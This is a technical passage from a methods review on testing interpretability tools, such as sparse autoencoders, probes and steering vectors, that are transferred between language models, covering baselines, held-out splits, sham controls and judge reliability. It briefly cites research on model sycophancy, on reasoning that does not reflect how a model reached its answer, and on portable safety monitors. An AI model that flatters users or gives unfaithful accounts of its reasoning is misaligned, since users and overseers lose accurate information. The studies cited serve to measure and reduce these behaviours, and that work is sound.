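Lieberum and colleagues compared transferred autoencoders with native ones in the easiest case, transfer from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, where the two models are so similar that no map is needed. They had the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses, then reconstructed its activations with autoencoders from the base model and with native ones. The base autoencoders increased the loss only slightly more than the native ones did, but the gap in unexplained variance was wider. They suspect that tuning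 mostly reweights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token. Missing the chat-specific features would increase the reconstruction error without much effect on the loss.

The native autoencoders may not have been as good as they could be, since their training texts were ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting rather than real conversations. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, made a stronger reference for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B by training the base autoencoders further on real chats. They report the recovered loss,

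$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction and $L_{\text{clean}}$ the loss with no replacement. On the model's own responses, the base autoencoders recovered 98% to 99% and the chat-trained ones 100%, which looks like a tie. But the base autoencoders added 0.13 to 0.18 to a clean loss of 0.30, and the chat-trained ones added only 0.02 to 0.04. The added loss was four to seven times larger at every layer tested.

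Recovered loss is a retained share that uses zeroing the activation as its lower baseline, which is very weak. Zeroing raises the loss by roughly 10 here, so almost any autoencoder scores close to 1. A random dictionary (a random set of directions $d_i$) would be a more demanding baseline.

The base autoencoders also reconstructed the refusal direction, which Yeo and colleagues wanted to study, less accurately than the chat-trained ones. The reconstruction had a cosine of 0.86 with the original, compared with 0.98 for the chat-trained autoencoders. This means that 26% of its squared length lay outside the original direction, instead of 4%. Anyone using a transferred autoencoder to study one behaviour should check how well it reconstructs that behaviour's direction, because the average loss can be low even when this error is large.

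Added loss can be negative. Lieberum and colleagues found that base autoencoders sometimes lowered the loss on users' prompts, probably because instruction tuning doesn't train a model to predict what users write. Yeo and colleagues found that most of the base autoencoders they tested also lowered the loss on harmful prompts. This measurement should therefore use text that the target model learned to produce.

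A researcher may also use the transferred autoencoder as a starting point for training on the target. Chen and colleagues did this with the Pythia pair and reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch. Fitting the maps took about 1% of the computation needed to train an autoencoder, although the saving depends on already having the source autoencoder. The native reference here should get the same total computation as the transferred autoencoder, including the computation used to fit the maps.

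### Mismatched maps and frozen dictionaries

A mismatched-pair map is a weak control for reconstruction if the map is a regression, because any useful map will beat it. With the texts wrongly paired, the best prediction of any activation is close to the average activation, so the autoencoder receives nearly the same input every time and explains almost no variance.

A mismatched rotation is a harder baseline to beat. Between models of equal width, applying a rotation and then its inverse loses no information, even if the rotation is wrong. A wrong rotation therefore preserves the angles between the source dictionary's features but points them in the wrong directions in the target model. If the correctly paired rotation does no better, the features' particular directions did not matter.

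A researcher has to replace the learned dictionary to find out how much it contributes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary autoencoders and three restricted versions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The first version fixes the directions $d_i$ at random values and trains only the rest of the autoencoder. The second, called "soft-frozen", lets each direction move but keeps its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The third freezes the detecting weights $W_e$ at random values.

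They tested reconstruction, probing with the single best feature, and causal editing. An edit might replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". It succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. These are the scores for one architecture at layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active features:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
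|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen detecting weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, while trained autoencoders scored 0.72 on both. However, the two baseline scores come from different versions of the baseline, and no single version matches the trained autoencoder on everything. Across all layers, models and architectures, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three training runs per version, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that the scores are equal.

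The soft-frozen version accounts for much of the apparent match. It was never significantly worse at editing, while the fully frozen versions were worse in 20 of 24 comparisons. But it is far from random. A direction that starts at the unit vector $r$ may move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

for any unit vector $u$ at right angles to $r$. In 2,304 dimensions a random direction has a typical cosine of 0.02 with any given feature of the model, so training can raise that cosine to about 0.6. Even with the limit tightened to 0.95, it can reach 0.31. The soft-frozen version is better understood as a partly trained dictionary, and the fully frozen ones are the proper lower references.

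A baseline that freezes part of the autoencoder at random values should freeze the part that the score depends on. Probing and interpretability scores use only the feature values, which the encoder computes. An autoencoder with frozen decoder directions can still learn its encoder weights, so a good probing score doesn't show that random features are good probes. With the encoder weights frozen instead, probing accuracy was 0.64, a lead over chance about 62% as large as the trained autoencoder's.

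How researchers draw the random directions also matters. In the test above, directions drawn evenly in all dimensions explained 43% of the variance, while those drawn with the covariance of real activations explained 57%. A map fitted to predict target activations probably gives any source dictionary some of this advantage, because it sends most vectors towards directions in which those activations vary. The fairest control is therefore to train an autoencoder with frozen random directions on the source model and transfer it with the same maps as the real one.

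A frozen dictionary trained directly on the target model is harder to beat because its detecting weights are trained on target activations. The autoencoder that Chen and colleagues transferred to Gemma 9B explains 58% of the variance, about the same as the frozen dictionaries on Gemma 2B. The models and sparsities differ, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better, but their similarity shows why a transferred autoencoder's score of 58% should be compared with the score of a frozen dictionary trained on the same model.

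### When the model itself is random

Researchers often measure interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it most. A second prompt then tests whether the description predicts where the feature is active. Korznikov and colleagues found that trained autoencoders scored 0.90 on average and soft-frozen ones 0.88, while guessing would score 0.5. With frozen detecting weights, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the score separates trained features from random ones in that case.

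Automated interpretability scores often fail to distinguish trained models from untrained ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar interpretability scores and reconstruction errors, especially the larger models. The interpretability scores fell to near chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

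Random models receive the same tokens as trained ones, so their features can also respond to one particular word, which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens, which is low when a feature responds to only one or a few tokens. This entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as features became more abstract, but stayed low in the random ones.

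| Score | Trained against frozen dictionary | Trained against random model |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Clear gap in every comparison | Often similar |
| Interpretability | Clear gap only with frozen detecting weights | Often similar |
| Probing with one feature | Small gap, significant in 21 of 30 | Not tested |
| Causal editing | Gap in 20 of 30, none for soft-frozen | Not tested |
| Token entropy | Not tested | Clear gap in later layers |

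A transferred autoencoder could get a high interpretability score even if the maps preserved little more than the current token's identity. Explained variance at equal sparsity can show that its dictionary is better than a random one, and token entropy can show whether its features represent more than single words. But an autoencoder can explain much of the variance without finding the right features. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four architectures that Korznikov and colleagues tested explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the features.

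The source features often already have descriptions, which allows a more direct test. Instead of writing new descriptions, the researcher can check whether each existing one predicts the transferred feature's activity in the target model. A random dictionary should fail this test because the descriptions are unrelated to its features.

Chen and colleagues ran a related check without descriptions. For each feature, they multiplied its activity by its direct effect on the score of the next token, then correlated this product between the source and target models. Most features had much higher correlations than with a random map. Structural features, which stay active when the content words of a sentence change, transferred most consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. However, the structural group includes features that respond only to a word such as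 "But", and random models also produce features of this kind. Some features had negative correlations, so their old labels could be misleading in the target model even when the average correlation is high.

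## Testing on inputs outside the fitting data

The comparisons so far assume that the test inputs were not used to build the tool or the map. If they were, a transferred tool can score well by reproducing its fitting data but may fail on the texts a user cares about.

### Four purposes, four sets of texts

A transfer test needs four sets of texts: one to fit the map, one with labels to fit the source tool, one to choose settings such as the layer and the strength, and one to produce the reported score. Every overlap between these sets leaks information from one step into another.

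| Overlap | What leaks |
|---|---|
| Map and test | The source model's own scores on the test texts |
| Labelled and test | The labels of the test texts |
| Selection and test | Luck, because the best of many settings is partly the luckiest |
| Map and labelled | The concept, which the map can then supply by itself |
| Labelled and selection | A preference for settings that overfit, such as too weak a penalty |

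Overlap between the map texts and the test texts is easy to miss because the map texts need no labels. Suppose the reverse map reproduces the source activations of the test texts exactly, so that $N h_B + c = h_A$. The transferred probe then gives every test text the source model's score, so it gets the source model's AUROC even if the target model does not represent the concept.

Leaked labels can have just as large an effect. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint planted in the question. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on its training texts, but only 0.61 to 0.70 on new questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Even these scores are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each probe's layer using the same test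 questions.

Selection on the test set is common in steering too. Syed, for example, used the test prompts to choose the best of three strengths. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, replaced one model's activations with mapped activations from another and counted how many wrong answers became right. The average on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 25%, but this average uses each model pair's best result from 128 combinations of layers and strength. If the results were independent, noise alone would raise the best of 128 by about 2.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten. Correlation between settings makes the increase smaller.

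In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) trained classifiers on one model's text embeddings, then used the same training texts to fit a map from a second model's embeddings to the first's. The classifiers lost at most 6 percentage points of accuracy on the mapped embeddings. A map fitted on those texts may preserve little besides the differences between the classes, so the accuracy is weaker evidence about the two models than it seems.

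Sadeghi and Becker fit the map on neutral text and the directions on one part of the labelled data. They choose among the directions on a second part and check the choice on a third. But their truthfulness labels and test questions both come from TruthfulQA, and they point out that a direction may do well because it suits that data set.

Related texts should also stay on the same side of the split. TruthfulQA lists several true and false answers to each question, so a random split of the answers can put nearly identical texts in both the fitting data and the test data.

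### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

As before, let the columns of $X_A$ and $X_B$ be the source and target activations on $n$ texts, and let $d_A$ be the source model's width. If $n \le d_A$ and the source activations are linearly independent, which they nearly always are, then $X_A^{\top} X_A$ has an inverse and the researcher can choose

$$M = X_B\,(X_A^{\top} X_A)^{-1} X_A^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad M X_A = X_B$$

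The fit is perfect whatever $X_B$ contains. If a matrix $P$ shuffles the columns of $X_B$, replacing $X_B$ with $X_B P$ gives a map that fits the mismatched pairs perfectly. Replacing $X_B$ with random numbers would also give a perfect fit.

Interpretability tools are often fitted on fewer examples than the model's width. Sudakov and colleagues, for example, had 1,030 training conversations, fewer than the width of any of their seven models. An unregularised linear map between two layers could have matched the activations from those conversations exactly, so only their results on 300 separate test prompts are informative.

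Having more texts than dimensions reduces the problem but does not remove it. On the fitting texts, an unregularised map explains about $d_A/n$ of the variance of a completely unrelated target. With a width of 4,096 and 12,800 texts, that is 32%. On new texts the same map does worse than always predicting the average. Its $R^2$, which is one minus the squared error divided by the variance, is then roughly

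$$-\frac{d_A}{n - d_A - 1} \approx -0.47$$

if the activations are normally distributed. Negative scores for mismatched-pair maps are therefore normal. Armstrong and colleagues measured −0.27 and −0.22 for theirs on held-out questions from two data sets, compared with 0.34 and 0.26 for the real maps.

A ridge penalty makes the fit inexact, but a weak penalty leaves it close to perfect. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) describes another remedy for having far fewer inputs than dimensions, aligning only a few dominant directions from each model. This helps if there are far fewer directions than inputs.

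Probes have the same weakness. When there are fewer labelled texts than dimensions, the probe that Sadeghi and Becker use approaches, as its penalty goes to zero, the part of the difference of means that is orthogonal to every training text's deviation from its class mean. In that limit, all the positive training texts get the same score, and all the negative ones share a different score. The training AUROC is therefore 1.00, and it would usually be 1.00 even with shuffled labels.

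### A ladder of held-out tests

New examples from the same data set rule out memorisation, but they still share many of the fitting data's properties. Harder tests use inputs that differ more from the fitting data.

| Test inputs | What they share with the fitting data | What a loss may mean |
|---|---|---|
| New examples | Topics, wording and source | The tool or the map memorised its texts |
| A category left out | Wording and source | The tool learned particular topics |
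| New wording or format | Content | The tool depends on phrasing |
| A new domain | The concept | The tool or the map works in one domain only |
| Deployment-like text | Possibly very little | Research data were cleaner or more balanced than real use |

The researcher also has to decide which fitting data should lack the new material. Bosco and Srinivasan left each category of harmful prompts out of both the texts used to fit the map and the labelled texts used to train the probe. Leaving a category out of only one of these sets would show where a loss comes from. If the transferred probe fails only when the category is missing from the map's texts, the loss comes from the map.

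Maps can fail badly in a new domain. Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on TruthfulQA and tested them on arithmetic problems, where the average $R^2$ was −3.83. When they fitted maps on arithmetic problems and tested them on TruthfulQA, the average was −1.73. The maps failed for all 20 pairs of models. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces.

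The scores don't establish that. Suppose a map gets every difference between arithmetic problems right, but all its predictions are off by the same vector $c$. If $V$ is the variance of the target activations,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert c \rVert^2}{V}$$

which is −3.83 when $\lVert c \rVert^2$ is 4.83 times $V$. Like the map's offset, a constant error of this kind affects neither a transferred steering vector nor a probe's AUROC within the new domain. Subtracting the new domain's mean from both the predictions and the true activations before computing $R^2$ would show how much of the failure matters for the tools.

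### Separating the shift from the transfer

A tool transferred from another model usually scores lower on harder tests, but so does a native tool, which is fitted directly on the new model. The researcher therefore has to run the native tool, and the baselines expected to score below it, at every level of difficulty. Both tools are built from the same labelled texts, so the test inputs differ from the fitting data in the same way for both.

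Take an invented probe for complaints, built from labelled product reviews. The lower reference is a random source direction sent through the same map.

| Test texts | Native | Transferred | Lower reference | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product reviews | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Customer-support chats | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 80% |
| Forum posts | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 46% |

The transferred probe does about equally badly on chats and forum posts, but for different reasons. On chats, the native probe falls by 0.17 and the transferred one by 0.15, so the change of data explains the loss and a better map would hardly help. On forum posts, the native probe still works, so the problem is in the transfer.

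The lower reference can also change the conclusion. If complaints were longer than other messages in the chats, a random direction might reach 0.68 on the chats. The retained share for the same two probes would then be $0.05/0.10$, or 50%.

Bakker and Louizos ran many of these comparisons on real probes in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026). Like Kim and Han, they use anchor texts instead of a regression map. They describe each activation by its angles to the activations of 300 or 600 anchors, and a probe trained on those angles can run on any model that has processed the same anchors. In the first three data sets below, the probe predicts the correct answer to a multiple-choice question just before the model answers. In the last two, it predicts whether a separate safety model will label the response unsafe.

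| Labels from → tested on | Raw activations, same model | Anchored, same model | Anchored, new model | Anchored, same model, no change of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA → SciQ | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| TruthfulQA → MMLU | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| SciQ → TruthfulQA | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| SciQ → MMLU | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| BeaverTails → Toxic-chat | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
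| Toxic-chat → BeaverTails | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Most of the loss in performance comes from the change in data. The anchored probe's performance drops by 0.14 between TruthfulQA and MMLU on its own model, and by only 0.01 more when the model changes too. The shift from BeaverTails, a curated set of prompts, to real conversations in Toxic-chat is the closest to deployment. There, the transferred probe retains 40% of the above-chance performance of a native probe fitted with Toxic-chat labels, and 75% of that of a native probe tested under the same shift.

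Chance (0.50) may be too low a baseline here. When Bakker and Louizos shuffled which anchor was which, transferred probes still scored about 0.58 on Toxic-chat. Using 0.58 as the baseline lowers the 75% to about 58%. However, they measured that score without changing the data set, so the shifted test needs its own shuffled runs.

How well a transferred probe compares also depends on the type of native probe, meaning one fitted on the target dataset. In one test, a probe fitted on competition maths problems was used to predict whether a model would solve the easier school problems in GSM8K. It scored 0.71, better than a native probe on raw activations (0.63) but worse than a native anchored probe (0.75).

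Raw-activation probes transferred directly between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and depth, had an average AUROC of 0.48, against 0.94 for anchored probes. Individual results for the raw probes ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, so, as with random directions, some probes separated the classes even though the average was near chance.

A shorter prompt that left out the instructions made the retained share misleadingly high. The native anchored probes for correct answers fell from an average of 0.94 to about 0.86, while the transferred ones stayed within about 0.01 of their original 0.90. The retained share rose from 91% to more than 100%, almost entirely because the native probes got worse.

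The native probe can also show when transfer has failed. On GPT-OSS-20B, which was not used to develop the probes, the transferred probe for maths scored 0.52. The native probe, trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself, scored 0.79, so the information was present in the model but the transferred probe missed it.

The behaviour of interest may also be rare in deployment-like text. Only 1% to 5% of newer models' responses to BeaverTails were unsafe, and one test set of 200 contained no unsafe responses, so its AUROC was undefined. Real users also tolerate only a limited number of false alarms. At a 10% false-alarm rate, with probes fitted and tested on Toxic-chat, the native anchored probe caught 66% of unsafe responses and the transferred one caught 53%, a wider gap than one would expect from their AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.84.

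A researcher should measure how much individual verdicts vary without a shift before attributing changes in them to the shift. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer. All the existing detectors lost at least 0.15 AUROC in new settings, but more than 80% of the changes in verdicts came from different random seeds rather than from the shift. Repeating the unshifted test with several seeds measures this baseline variation, and averaging across seeds may remove much of the instability.

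### Surface cues and untrained networks

A probe can also pass a held-out test by detecting something simpler than the concept. Harmful prompts may be shorter than harmless ones or use different verbs, and both models' activations will reflect such differences. A *surface-only probe* checks for this by training a classifier on features of the text, such as words, length and punctuation, rather than on activations.

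If the surface-only probe does well, the researcher needs a *surface-matched* test set. Bosco and Srinivasan built one by filling hand-written templates with harmful and harmless actions of the same length. A probe on Falcon-Mamba's activations scored 0.99 on these prompts, compared with 0.54 for the surface-only probe. They also wrapped both harmful and harmless training prompts in jailbreak templates so the detector could not rely on the wrapper.

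The 0.54 is less informative if the surface-only probe is weak. The action words still differ between the two classes, and a text classifier with word embeddings might recognise unfamiliar harmful verbs. Templates are also narrower than natural prompts, so matched sets should supplement the other tests. When the label concerns the model's own answer, the output is another possible shortcut. Sadeghi and Becker probe for whether a model can reach the right answer, so they compare their probe with a baseline that needs no access to activations, the entropy of the first answer token.

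Some properties of the input can be decoded from any network, even an untrained one. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that, with enough random features, a linear probe can read out almost any smooth property of the input. In their simulation, about 100 random features were enough to recover two hidden quantities almost perfectly. A high probe score on its own may therefore reflect the number of features rather than what the network learned.

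Their main experiment combines a change of domain with an untrained control. They drew scenes of people and animals with the same layout in two visual styles and trained probes to read positions from the image model DINOv3. The scores below are correlations between the predicted and true positions.

| Network | Same style | Other style |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Same architecture, random weights | 0.51 | 0.23 |

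The gap between the pretrained and untrained networks is about 0.4 in both columns, and Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that what pretraining adds is independent of style. The evidence is clearest for the animals, where the untrained network's correlation across styles was zero or negative and the pretrained one's was about 0.76. Without the untrained network as a control, 0.65 would look like a partial failure to generalise.

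The constant gap depends partly on the choice of score. Squaring the correlations gives a rough measure of explained variance, and on that scale the gap shrinks from about 0.57 to 0.37. The fixed ridge penalty also put the untrained network at a disadvantage. Tuning the penalty reduced the gap within a style from 0.41 to 0.22.

They centred the activations separately for each style, which tests whether the probe's direction transfers without penalising it for a shift in the average. Even then, differences in scale pushed the raw $R^2$ as low as −58.8, while the correlations stayed clearly positive. This is a reason to read Armstrong and colleagues' strongly negative map scores with caution.

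For a tool transferred between language models, the equivalent control is an untrained copy of the target model. The researcher fits the map to the copy's activations, transfers the same probe and runs it on every test set. If the probe does nearly as well on the untrained copy as on the trained model, it probably depends on cues that come directly from the input tokens.

### Steering vectors under shift

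*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) recounts the main early study of steering vectors outside their original data. Tan and colleagues (2024) tested the vectors on a Llama 2 and a Qwen model and found that the effect varied widely between inputs and was the opposite of what was intended for many of them. The vectors were consistently less effective with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The same behaviours tended to be steerable in both models, which suggests that the data set matters more than the model.

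Nguyen and colleagues also found that results depended on the data. They steered Gemma 3 12B to mention planted hints in its reasoning. When they built and tested vectors on the same data set, the share of responses that mentioned the hint rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Vectors from the other data sets did about as well as the matching ones. So if a transferred vector's effect drops from 26 points on MMLU to 6 on GPQA, the transfer may not have weakened it, because a native vector would show the same drop.

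The reported effect is the difference between the number of responses that start to mention the hint and the number that stop. This is a sensible precaution because an indiscriminate intervention can cause many changes in both directions.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested steering vectors for 36 writing styles. They chose the layer and strength using short questions like those used to build the vectors, then steered summaries and emails. Many styles, including second-person narration, were weaker in the summaries and emails than in the short answers, while the style of a tweet was stronger. But a different language model judged the summaries and emails, on a different scale, so some of the difference may come from the change in scoring. Using the same judge and scale for both sets of texts would have avoided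 this problem.

The size of a shift away from the fitting data does not reliably predict how much worse a tool will work. *The Score Is Not the Structure* reports that adding one language's direction for grammatical agreement while the model read other languages strengthened its preference for grammatical sentences more than adding a random direction of the same size. However, the benefit did not follow the grammatical distance between the languages. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) proposes predicting how reliably steering works from how well the fitting activations separate into two groups. Nguyen and colleagues found no relation between probe AUROC and steering effect across their four kinds of hint, though four is too few to rule one out. For now, researchers have to test the tool in each new setting.

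In that test, the native, transferred and random vectors should keep the strengths chosen on the selection texts. Their side effects need checking again, because Sadeghi and Becker warn that vectors with equal KL on neutral text may disrupt a particular task by different amounts.

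## Testing the tool by intervening on the behaviour of interest

The most direct test of a transferred steering vector is to apply it and measure what the target model does. The result is easy to misread because the vector may raise the score without affecting the intended behaviour, and a failure may come from faulty code or a task on which no intervention could have helped.

### Choosing the behaviour and the intervention

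The researcher should choose the behaviour, its measure and the prompts before seeing any results, and should include prompts on which the behaviour ought to stay the same. Luo and colleagues tested steering vectors meant to reduce sycophancy on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They used two models and two ways of scoring. In all four combinations, steering made the model favour the correct answer more when the user was wrong. But in three of them it also made the model favour the correct answer less when the user was right, so the vector had probably made the model contradict users in general.

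In the fourth case, Qwen3-14B passed both tests when the researchers scored complete answer choices. But when it wrote freely, human raters found that steering made it give the correct fact to mistaken users only 1.6 percentage points more often. Anyone who cares about the model's written answers should therefore measure them directly.

There are three main ways to intervene, and they test different claims.

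| Intervention | Formula | What an effect suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | $h' = h + \alpha v$ | The direction can produce the behaviour |
| Removing | $h' = h - \big((h-\mu)^{\top} d\big)\, d$ | The model was relying on the direction |
| Replacing | $h' = M h_A + b$ | The translated activation can do the original's job |

The removal formula comes from *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which describes experiments on the language a model writes in. The formula sets the activation's component along the unit vector $d$ to that of a reference activation $\mu$, usually an average.

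Removal needs a more accurate direction than addition does. Suppose the target model stores the concept as $a\,d$, and the transferred unit vector $u$ has a cosine of $c$ with $d$. Removing $u$ leaves

$$a\,(d - c\,u), \qquad \text{whose component along } d \text{ is } a\,(1 - c^2)$$

If a transferred vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept's direction in the new model, removing it leaves 64% of the concept's component. When the vector is added instead, a higher strength can compensate for its weaker effect, but full removal has no strength setting to increase. A transferred vector may therefore steer well and still fail a removal test, even in a model that relies on the concept.

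Replacement changes the most, because it discards everything else in the activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how interventions often push activations outside their natural range, which can be harmless but can also activate pathways the model does not normally use. So if the model gives the right answer after a replacement, that is weak evidence about how it normally reaches that answer.

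### Sweeping strengths and recording the damage

Comparing two vectors at a single strength doesn't show whether the weaker one needs a higher strength or can never have as large an effect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) uses two terms from pharmacology for this distinction: potency is how little strength a vector needs to have an effect, and efficacy is the largest effect it can have. The figures in this invented example are percentages of responses that show the behaviour.

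| Vector | Strength 2 | Strength 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 40 | 72 |
| Transferred, less potent | 20 | 60 |
| Transferred, less effective | 20 | 36 |

Both transferred vectors have a retained share of 50% at strength 2, but at strength 18 the first reaches 83% while the second is still at 50%. The sweep should also include negative strengths, which revealed the damage in Jung and colleagues' Gemma pilot.

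The extra strength may come with more side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, varied the strength of steering methods on two Gemma 2 models and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, maths, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, among other things. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Whenever an activation method made the model express the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did, it also did more damage overall.

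The gap was large for the difference-of-means vector, the kind most transfer studies use. On the smaller Gemma, with a judge scoring from 0 to 2, this vector raised expression of the concept by 0.31 and lowered relevance to the instruction by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. Prompting raised expression by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. Prompting needs no map, so a claim that a transferred vector is useful should include a comparison with prompting.

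Yang and colleagues also found that some weak pushes improved scores unrelated to the concept. Pushing in the opposite direction removed these gains or turned them into losses, so the gains depended on the direction and not just on disturbing the model slightly. A researcher who tests only one sign could see such a gain and wrongly conclude that the push has no side effects.

### Sham interventions and positive controls

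A *sham intervention* runs the intervention code in a way that should change nothing. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) used four: adding a vector of zeros, returning the activation unchanged, replacing it with itself during the same run, and replacing it with a saved copy. All 1,344 sham runs had an effect of exactly zero. The saved copy is particularly useful because it can expose errors in matching up token positions or storing numbers.

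The researcher would also see an effect of exactly zero if the code never applied any intervention. The test therefore needs a *positive control*, an intervention already known to work. Before interpreting failures on other behaviours, Luo and colleagues confirmed that a vector for continuing English text in French passed their full set of tests in both models they used.

The positive control can itself fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of whether features in Pythia models affect the prediction of particular words. The positive control removed the direction along which the word's score rises fastest, which should harm predictions of that word more than other predictions. At layer 8 of the 160-million-parameter model, it did so for every feature, and the test detected all of them. At layer 8 of the 410-million-parameter model, it had the opposite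 effect for 93% of the features, and the test detected 7%. That low detection rate is weak evidence about the test, because for most features the control did not produce the effect the test was meant to detect.

A positive control in one setting does not validate the tool in another. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, added a known task vector to Qwen2.5 7B. The vector raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unstated, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. A test of whether a transferred vector can override an instruction therefore needs a positive control in which a known vector does so.

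The obvious positive control for a transferred vector is the native vector, applied at the same layer and on the same prompts. If neither vector works, the experiment has not tested the transfer.

### Checking the judge

Researchers usually have a language model score steered text, and that model may make different mistakes on it than on ordinary text. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), the judge counted 46.3% of responses to harmless requests as refusals, while a rule that searched for phrases such as "I cannot help" counted 34.4%. The two methods agreed on 85.2% of responses. These figures imply that only the judge counted a refusal in about 13.4% of responses and only the rule did in about 1.5%, so the judge counted the refusal in nearly all the disagreements. If steering makes refusals vaguer, a phrase rule will miss more of them at high steering strengths and understate the effect.

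People therefore need to rate some of the outputs, without knowing which vector produced them. The sample should cover every steering strength and the control vectors. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes such a check with 30 people and 200 texts at four strengths. Between no steering and the highest strength, the average human score rose by 1.54 points on a five-point scale and the judge's by 1.76, so the judge overstated the effect by about 14%. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores for brevity but only 0.44 for informality, where the human raters also agreed least with one another.

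Judges can be reliable about the intended behaviour but less reliable about side effects. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), human annotators agreed with the judge on 99% of sentiment labels and 97% of topic labels, but only 73% of fluency scores. Agreement can be high for broader labels. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), the judge and humans labelled 600 outputs as too weakly steered, successful or too strongly steered, and their labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

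Luo and colleagues required their judge to score at least 0.80 against human labels (macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight). It scored 0.56, so they based their main conclusions about free text on the human ratings. Setting the threshold in advance made it harder to keep a judge just because it happened to give good results.

### Translated activations that fit well and break the model

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tested whether one model could use another's activations directly. They fitted a linear map from layer 8 of Pythia-160M to layer 16 of Pythia-410M. On activations scaled to unit length, the map's predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true activations and explained 88% of the variance.

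Both models then read the same 396 questions, each with a passage that required several steps of reasoning. The researchers put the translated activations into the larger model and counted how often its response contained the correct answer as a whole word or phrase.

| Condition | Score | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.088 | The model's ordinary performance |
| Text written by the source model, instead of the passage | 0.083 | Whether the source can help through ordinary text |
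| Translated activations added weakly | 0.093 | Whether a small push helps |
| Partial replacement (strength 0.30) | 0.049 | Whether the harm grows with the amount replaced |
| Full replacement | 0.003 | Whether the translated activations can stand in for the originals |
| Full replacement at native length | 0.008 | Whether wrong length alone caused the failure |
| The target's own activations put back | 0.088 | Whether the code itself does damage |
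| Random vectors of native length | 0.000 | Whether any vector of the right length would do |
| Zeros | 0.003 | Whether the translation is better than nothing |
| Another question's translated activations | 0.006 | Whether the right question matters |
| The same, leaving out 13 questions with no partner of equal length | 0.005 | Whether questions paired with themselves affected the row above |

Fully replacing the model's activations with the map's predictions reduced the number of correct answers from 35 to 1, the same as replacing them with zeros. The sham replacement caused no drop, so the damage came from the predicted activations. A map can therefore predict activations well and still produce ones that the target model cannot use.

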